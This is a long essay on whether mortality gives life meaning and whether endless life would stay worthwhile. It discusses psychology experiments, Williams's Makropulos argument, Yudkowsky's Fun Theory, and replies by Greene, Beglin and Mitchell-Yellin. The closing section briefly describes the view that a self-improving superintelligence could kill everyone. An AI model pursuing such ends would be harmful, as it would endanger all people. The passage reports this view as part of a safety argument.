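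### Reminders of death

If death gives life value by making it scarce, reminding people of death should make them value life more. King, Hicks and Abdelkhalik (2009) tested this in *Death, Life, Scarcity, and Value*. They had 281 undergraduates search a puzzle for either death words, such as "tombstone", or words about pain, then rate their lives on four scales from 1 to 7. Those who had looked for death words gave higher ratings on all four. They averaged 5.14 against 4.68 on one measure of meaning in life, and 5.01 against 4.46 on satisfaction with life. A separate group of 89 people did the same puzzles and rated products such as toasters and phones, and the death words made no difference to their ratings.

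People might have rated their lives highly to defend themselves against a frightening thought, so King and colleagues also tested the link in reverse. If people associate value with scarcity, telling them that life is valuable should bring death to mind. The researchers told some passers-by that a human body was worth $45 million, told others that it was worth $4.50, and gave a third group no information. Everyone then completed word fragments such as "coff_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of five possible death words, the $45 million group produced an average of 2.30, compared with 1.84 and 1.70 for the other groups. Students who had spent three minutes writing about why human life is meaningful produced 2.0, while those who argued the opposite and those who wrote nothing produced 1.2.

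This is decent evidence that people link death with the value of life, but it does not show that life needs death to have value. Even the students who looked for pain words rated their lives above the middle of every scale. The ratings also came straight after the puzzle, so the boost may have been brief. Other effects of death reminders, including the one on patience, have failed to replicate. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which people who had answered questions about their own death judged an essay setting humans apart from animals more favorably. They found no such effect among 128 volunteers.

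Trisel cites other studies in which reminders of death turned people away from wealth and fame and towards close relationships, but says it is not yet clear whether their behaviour changes for long. Thinking about death can also discourage people. Trisel imagines a writer with terminal cancer who does not start a short story because she won't live to see how readers receive it.

In any case, the motivation comes from believing that death is near. Trisel points out that an immortal who wrongly thought he was dying might also make more of his life. Carnegie Mellon University used to invite professors to imagine that they were dying and to talk about what mattered most to them. Healthy people could do this, and presumably immortals could too, though with less conviction.

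One commenter under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* proposed comparing countries to see whether people feel more meaning where lives are short. The commenter was fairly sure they don't, having found no link between longer lives and ennui in national statistics. A later study looked at wealth, which tends to go with long life. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used a Gallup survey of 132 countries, covering more than 140,000 people according to the Association for Psychological Science. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but the sense of meaning was higher in poor ones. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a later research review, gives the correlation between the two national averages as −0.33, which is modest.

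The commenter's guess therefore looks doubtful, but the result gives little support to the idea that death is the source of meaning. Oishi and Diener found that greater religiosity in poor countries explained part of the difference, even after they accounted for education, fertility and individualism. Many religious people believe in life after death. If their faith gives them a sense of meaning, some of that meaning may come from expecting to live for ever.

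### Choosing when to die

The philosopher Todd May, writing on a *New York Times* blog, argued that when "there is always time for everything, there is no urgency for anything". He also thought that people can take their lives seriously because they can't control when they will die. A post in *The New Atlantis* quoted him with approval, but suggested that if medicine could halt ageing, people's lives would become farcical because they would have to control when they died. It argued that they could live on without limits, which would be empty, or choose to die to avoid that, which would be tragically absurd.

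The first half of this dilemma assumes that a life without limits becomes empty, which is the old objection that immortals would get bored. The second half exaggerates how much control people would have. If ageless people had a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of involuntary death, one in 200 would die within ten years and half within about 1,400. People can already choose to die, as the post admits, and this doesn't make a farce of the lives of those who go on living. This would change if accidents also became avoidable and every death had to be a choice.

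Yudkowsky himself evidently wrote the comment that answered the post with his essay, since a reply addresses him by name. The reply makes a good point against his pairs. People know about mortality from the whole history of the species, but about immortality only from thought experiments. Mortal life has also produced urgency and the rest without anyone designing them, whereas immortals might have to invent replacements. The café certificates support this to some extent. Yudkowsky can write down a reason for an immortal to start today, but that reason may not be enough to get anyone out of the house.

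### Friendship for its own sake

Yudkowsky's own answer, that people value friendship and learning for their own sake, does not depend on the pairs. If he is right, friendship would keep its worth without death, so life doesn't need death to have meaning.

He doesn't argue for the premise, but Trisel offers some support. Psychologists distinguish intrinsic motivation, which comes from interest or enjoyment, from extrinsic motivation, which comes from outside rewards and pressures. Trisel counts the thought of death as extrinsic and notes that it doesn't lead people to any particular activity. Einstein wrote that he did science out of a longing to understand nature "and by no other feelings". Nelson Mandela told the court at his trial that he had hoped to serve his people. Neither mentioned mortality as his motive, so Trisel concludes that a meaningful life does not require thinking about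 death.

Mandela is an awkward example, because he ended the same speech by saying that he was prepared to die for his ideal. The thought of death may not have set him to work, but people admire him partly because he risked it. His case supports the claim that death colours particular things, and Yudkowsky's comparison with the landscape behind the Mona Lisa's smile seems too dismissive of that claim. Without death, a wedding vow or a kind word might lose little, but Mandela's example would lose something central. Someone could fairly regret losing that kind of courage from the world and still think that ending death was worth it.

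Yudkowsky has even less to offer on priorities. He tells readers to do the right thing without needing an excuse, but people often fail to do things they value for their own sake. In the texting experiment, most of those offered the chance to text a neglected friend chose the boring task instead, although they had picked someone they felt close to and would find it pleasant to text. They lacked a push to act on the friendship they already valued. Hagen and O'Brien found that people delayed partly because they wanted their return to be "extra special" after so long. People were less reluctant when the researchers helped them see any chance to return as special enough.

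## Would an endless life stay worth living? The Singularity Institute's transhumanist case

If friendship and learning are worth having for their own sake, more years of them look better than fewer. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, but not in his essay on immortality from the same year.

### Why stop at 150?

Yudkowsky begins with two cases that he insists are not trick questions. A six-year-old girl is lying unconscious on a railway line, and a 45-year-old man has an illness that won't kill him but will badly reduce his quality of life. Anyone who could would save the girl and cure the man. The rule seems to be that life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad. By the same rule, if medicine made it possible, we should save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and restore the health of a 120-year-old who was starting to feel slightly ill.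 People who approve of only the early rescues must think that life turns from good to bad at some age, and Yudkowsky asks which age and why.

Yudkowsky regards any age beyond which longer life stops being good as a special case that needs a justification. Transhumanism "requires fewer bits to specify" because it applies one rule at every age. He treats how long people can live as a question for experiment, separate from the moral question of whether a longer life would be good. He thinks a healthy life of any length would be good if it were possible. He argues about intelligence in the same way, much as Bostrom and Ord do with their reversal test. If it is good to protect a boy from a disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is also good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120.

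But the value of extra years could fade gradually rather than drop suddenly at some age. Suppose that a year of healthy life is worth one unit at birth and 1/300 of a unit less with each birthday. A further year is still worth half a unit at 150, nothing at 300 and less than nothing after that. Someone who believed this would rescue everyone in Yudkowsky's examples and still reject an unlimited lifespan. Or the value might keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If the first year is worth one unit and each later year is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless life is worth 100 units, and the first 80 years account for 55 of them. More life would then always be better, as Yudkowsky says, but an endless life would be worth less than twice as much as an 80-year one.

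His appeal to simplicity is a weak answer to this, since the moral rule need not mention age at all. The rule could be that life is good for as long as it contains enough worth having. Whether it still does at 300 would then be a question about people rather than ethics. *Longevity*, a philosophy article, gives the example of a woman who enjoys a beach holiday every summer. She may look forward to the next one, but one holiday more or less makes no difference to the value of a normal life. If extra centuries brought mainly more holidays, they might add very little value.

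Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks 80 years are enough simply because that is the usual lifespan, but it doesn't show that life would stay good forever.

### Schaub's doubts

Diana Schaub, a political scientist on the President's Council on Bioethics, replied to de Grey in *Ageless Mortals*, part of a December 2007 online debate in Cato Unbound. She welcomed the rise in American life expectancy from 48 to 78, granted for the sake of argument that people might one day live for 1,000 years, and tried to imagine how such long lives might go wrong. She wasn't quite willing to call agelessness undesirable, but she was convinced that lives of that length would produce a dystopia.

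Schaub starts with dog lovers who have lost so many dogs that they can't face another puppy, and asks how a person of 370 would feel about pet number thirty-something. She recognises that ageless people would lose each other less often, but their marriages might not last nine centuries. They would then have to keep finding the energy for new love as disappointments and betrayals piled up, and their spirits would age even though their bodies didn't. This is possible, but she offers no evidence that such losses add up over a lifetime, and many people who lose a husband or wife love again.

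Her political worries are harder for Yudkowsky to answer, because they would remain even if every long life were good for the person living it. His rule about rescuing people doesn't cover what the rescued might do to everyone else. Stalin might have ruled for 1,000 years. A country whose old people never made way for younger ones could become "petrified in its ways and views". Treatments that slow ageing might also reduce fertility, as they seem to in animals.

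Ronald Bailey replied in Cato Unbound's *Do We Need Death?* (2007) that the evidence supports the opposite view, because innovation has been fastest where people live longest. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that longer lives account for about 40 per cent of the rise in American living standards since 1900. Neither point is strong evidence about 1,000-year lives. Wealth and science also lengthen lives, and much of the past century's gain in life expectancy came from saving infants, which did not keep old people in their jobs longer. Nordhaus estimated the value of the added years themselves, not their effect on inventiveness.

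### The Makropulos case

Bernard Williams argued that a long enough life must go bad for the person living it. His 1973 essay takes its title and its example from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her, and she has not aged past about 42. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and she finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks anyone who lived long enough would eventually become as indifferent as she did.

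Williams's argument depends on what gives people a reason to go on living. Many desires, which he calls conditional, assume that one will be alive. A person with a bad tooth wants to see a dentist if she is going to live, but she does not want to live in order to see the dentist. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see an injustice put right, can itself be a reason to stay alive. Williams thinks a person has reason to want a distant future only if she will really be the one living it and it offers something to the categorical desires she has now.

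Williams argues that nobody can meet both conditions forever. A person's character limits which experiences can mean anything to them. If their character stays the same, they will eventually have had all those experiences and become bored. If it changes enough to prevent this, the person enjoying life in the year 3000 may not be the one who wanted to live that long, or may care about nothing the earlier person cared about. A series of separate lives, each with no memory of the last, fails for the same reason.

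Williams concluded that "in a sense, death gives the meaning to life", almost exactly the phrase Yudkowsky heard from Hurlbut. But unlike the people Yudkowsky complains about, Williams also held that death is an evil for anyone who still has something to live for. He would therefore have agreed that death would come too early for a healthy woman of 95 who is halfway through a book she longs to finish.

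The claim about change is the weaker part of the argument. People's tastes and ambitions change a great deal between 20 and 80, yet few people conclude that their younger self has ceased to exist. Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites experiments by Strohminger and Nichols, who asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance after forty years. People were most likely to call the acquaintance a different person if his moral character had changed, for instance if he no longer cared about others' suffering. Changes in memory, personality or preferences mattered less. On this view, an immortal could give up the violin for chemistry and still be the same person. The evidence is limited, because people may have meant only that the acquaintance was very unlike his old self.

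Mitchell-Yellin also argues that if sharing categorical desires is what makes someone the same person over time, and Elina has lost all of hers, then by Williams's own test she is no longer Elina. She can't have become bored, because she stopped existing before the boredom began. Williams could reply that she still has the desires but they no longer move her. He would then have to explain what makes a desire move someone, and he couldn't do that by appealing to the desires alone.

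### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky had started work on the problem of boredom in January 2002, in the essay *Singularity Fun Theory*. He wanted to show that at least one kind of fun, solving new and complicated problems, need never run out. A person learns a lot from solving their first Rubik's Cube, including how a sequence of moves can change a few pieces and leave the rest alone, but much less from solving the next one. A cleverer mind would tire of cubes even sooner, because it would see that a four-dimensional cube is much the same puzzle. But it could also work on problems that humans can't understand, just as apes can't understand the cube. Yudkowsky guessed that steady gains in intelligence would make the supply of fun grow exponentially, but admitted that he couldn't prove it mathematically.

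The essay also proposes attaching emotions to these problems, so that each part of a solution would bring its own tension and satisfaction. Yudkowsky worried more about love. In a safe world you might never be able to save your partner's life, or do anything for them that they couldn't do for themselves. He suggested an elaborate game in which a partner badly wants something and can't win it alone, though he wasn't sure future people should have to be even that unhappy. He was happy to lose other emotions, and said life doesn't lose meaning if you are never afraid of snakes.

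The 2002 page is now marked as obsolete and replaced by the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of LessWrong posts that Yudkowsky had completed by January 2009. In one of them, *Complex Novelty*, he responds to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. The character Peer lives as a computer simulation and can alter his own mind. He has written more than 300 comic operas, made discoveries in mathematics and studied the brain for 67 years. He now carves table legs, has finished 162,329 of them, and has made himself love the work. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying and asks whether anyone would really run out of better things to do.

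Yudkowsky accepts that learning uses up fun, because "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice". Enjoyable problems are neither trivial nor impossible, and as people learn, some become too easy while others come within reach. He no longer needs the supply to grow exponentially. Suppose a mind at level N has N² enjoyable problems. It has 10,000 at level 100 and 10,201 at level 101, so a mind that rises one level a year and solves fewer than 200 problems a year will never run out.

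Yudkowsky also sees the busy beaver problem as a sign that deep discoveries never end. The problem is to find the longest that a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, can run before it stops, if it has N internal states and starts with a blank tape. For one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five the answer is 47,176,870, which mathematicians suspected when he wrote the essay and proved in 2024. For six, the longest run known when he wrote it took a number of steps with 2,880 digits. No program can work out the answer for every N, so no fixed set of methods will ever be enough, and larger machines must keep doing things that smaller ones don't explain. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive.

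It shows that there will always be more to find out, but not that anyone will care. One reader could not see why solving the nth random mathematical problem was better than turning the nth table leg. Another found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than one of pure pleasure, and compared the proving to the labour of Sisyphus. Yudkowsky had expected this complaint, and said that the post dealt only with novelty and that Peer was doing more than one thing wrong.

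The argument also applies only to people who keep getting smarter. A mind that stays at one level would eventually run out of new problems, though this would take a very long time. This may be why Yudkowsky, when he gave Hurlbut eternal life in the 2007 essay, also gave him an extra IQ point every year. But after gaining 1,000 points, Hurlbut would probably have a very different character, which brings back Williams's question of whether he is still the man who wanted to live. The most natural answer is that children already go through a change like this. A six-year-old would find most adult pleasures baffling, but people don't think of growing up as a kind of death.

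### Forgetting

Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, offers almost the opposite solution. People get bored because they remember having done something before. Someone who orders the same meal at the same table in the same restaurant can find it all fresh if they have forgotten the last visit. Williams assumes that immortals would forget nothing, but Greene sees no reason why a longer life should bring a better memory, and an infinite memory would presumably need an infinitely large brain. If memories faded as they do now, a person could keep the same character forever and never feel that they were repeating anything. Greene suggests leaving at least a few hundred years between close repetitions.

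Greene thinks an immortal who forgets her early life can still be the same person, because her memories overlap. At 500 she remembers being 450, and at 450 she remembered being 400, even if she has lost every memory of her first century. If she got bored anyway, medicine might treat it. Antidepressants already change people's brains, and nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become someone else.

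*Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, takes the idea to an extreme. Two people watch ornamental carp, whose memories supposedly last thirty seconds. The carp are never bored, because even a fish they have known for a hundred years seems like a stranger. Yudkowsky had made a similar joke in *Complex Novelty*, suggesting that Peer could become stupid enough to find making table legs difficult again.

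Greene's immortals are much better off than the carp, because they remember enough to raise children and write books. Forgetting keeps the repeated centuries from being boring, but that doesn't show that they add anything. Greene mentions a view on which repeated pleasures contribute nothing to how well a life goes, and says that refuting an upper limit of this kind is beyond the scope of the article. This reply to Williams therefore leaves open the possibility that extra years gradually stop mattering.

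### Caring

Beglin's *Should I Choose to Never Die?* (2017) defends Williams in a way that suggests Yudkowsky was working on the wrong problem. Many critics read Williams as saying that Elina had run out of new things to do. Beglin thinks she could have plenty left to do and still be unable to care about any of it. Boredom in this sense is a failure in how a person relates to the world, so an endless supply of new problems would not cure it.

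Beglin illustrates how such a failure might happen with the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an artificial intelligence and then learns that she is also in love with 641 other people. She may love him no less, but his place in her life looks smaller. An immortal who had 641 great loves one after another might come to see each as a similarly small part of their life. When mortals commit themselves to a person or a cause, they give up others they will never have time for, and their lives come to stand for what they chose. Beglin fears that endless time would dilute that meaning.

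An endless life might not dilute everything. Beglin accepts that a love could matter fully while it lasted, whatever came before or after, and that someone could dedicate an endless life to a task that is never finished, such as promoting justice. So he doesn't claim that boredom is inevitable, but he concludes that people should hesitate to give up the ability to die, because anyone who does so and then stops caring will be miserable for ever. That is a good reason to refuse the sentence Yudkowsky imposes on Hurlbut. It has much less force against the agelessness that de Grey wanted, since people who had only stopped ageing could still die.

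Williams's argument is also meant to cover lives that are very long but not endless. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) summarises it as the claim that any radically extended life would eventually reach a stage of indifference so bad that it would be better to die first. But if indifference sets in at 900, the argument gives no reason to die at 80. Someone who fully accepted it could still want the 800 good years, and would only need to be able to end their life before the indifference began.

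Yudkowsky has a partial answer to Beglin in *In Praise of Boredom*, another post in the Sequence. He argues that people should seek novelty in the middle range of activities but never get bored with the most basic, such as breathing, or the highest, such as valuing other minds. He concedes that human boredom probably doesn't work like this, so he is describing how minds ought to be designed rather than predicting how an ageless person would feel.

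Mitchell-Yellin thinks valuing is already fairly durable. Someone who wants a watch stops wanting it once they have it, but they can go on valuing it for decades, looking after it and minding when it gets scratched. A woman who marries at 18 can still be holding her husband's hand when he dies in his eighties. The greater danger to an immortal, in his view, is that the world will lose what she values. It makes no sense to keep protecting a watch that has been melted down, and over thousands of years landscapes, professions and works of art would disappear too. Ageless friends would be some protection against this, but the Singularity would not, because Yudkowsky hoped it would change the world faster and more thoroughly than anything in history.

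### Long life and the Institute

De Grey advised the Singularity Institute, though ageing was not its field. In a 2007 talk, Yudkowsky said that an AI able to improve itself might heal the sick or wipe out the human species, depending on how it was made, and that he was researching how to keep such a system's goals stable. The boredom argument also mattered to this work. According to a passage from the Sequence on LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, people may lose the motivation to work towards a future that nobody can imagine wanting to live in. Yudkowsky also had a personal reason to hate death. After his brother died, he wrote that he wondered at the strength of atheists who accept death without a transhumanist's hope. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who also writes on LessWrong, quoted this in *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), whose title reflects his own milder view.

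By Yudkowsky's own values, the people he complains about in the essay had good reason to ask whether the Singularity would come in their lifetimes, since they might live for 80 years or 8,000 depending on the date. *Immortalism*, a more recent LessWrong essay, gives this as a reason to act, arguing that AI may outthink the best human teams "within our lifetimes" and so make it possible to defeat death. But hurrying could also kill people. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even if a safe superintelligence would end death on the day it arrived, waiting a year for it would save more of the people now living than would die during the wait, provided the delay cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

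Yudkowsky now thinks the danger is far greater than that. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. This fits the rule he set out in 2007, because people who could live for 1,000 years have more to lose from extinction than people who expect another 40. But a halt would also mean that many people alive today would die of old age while they waited.
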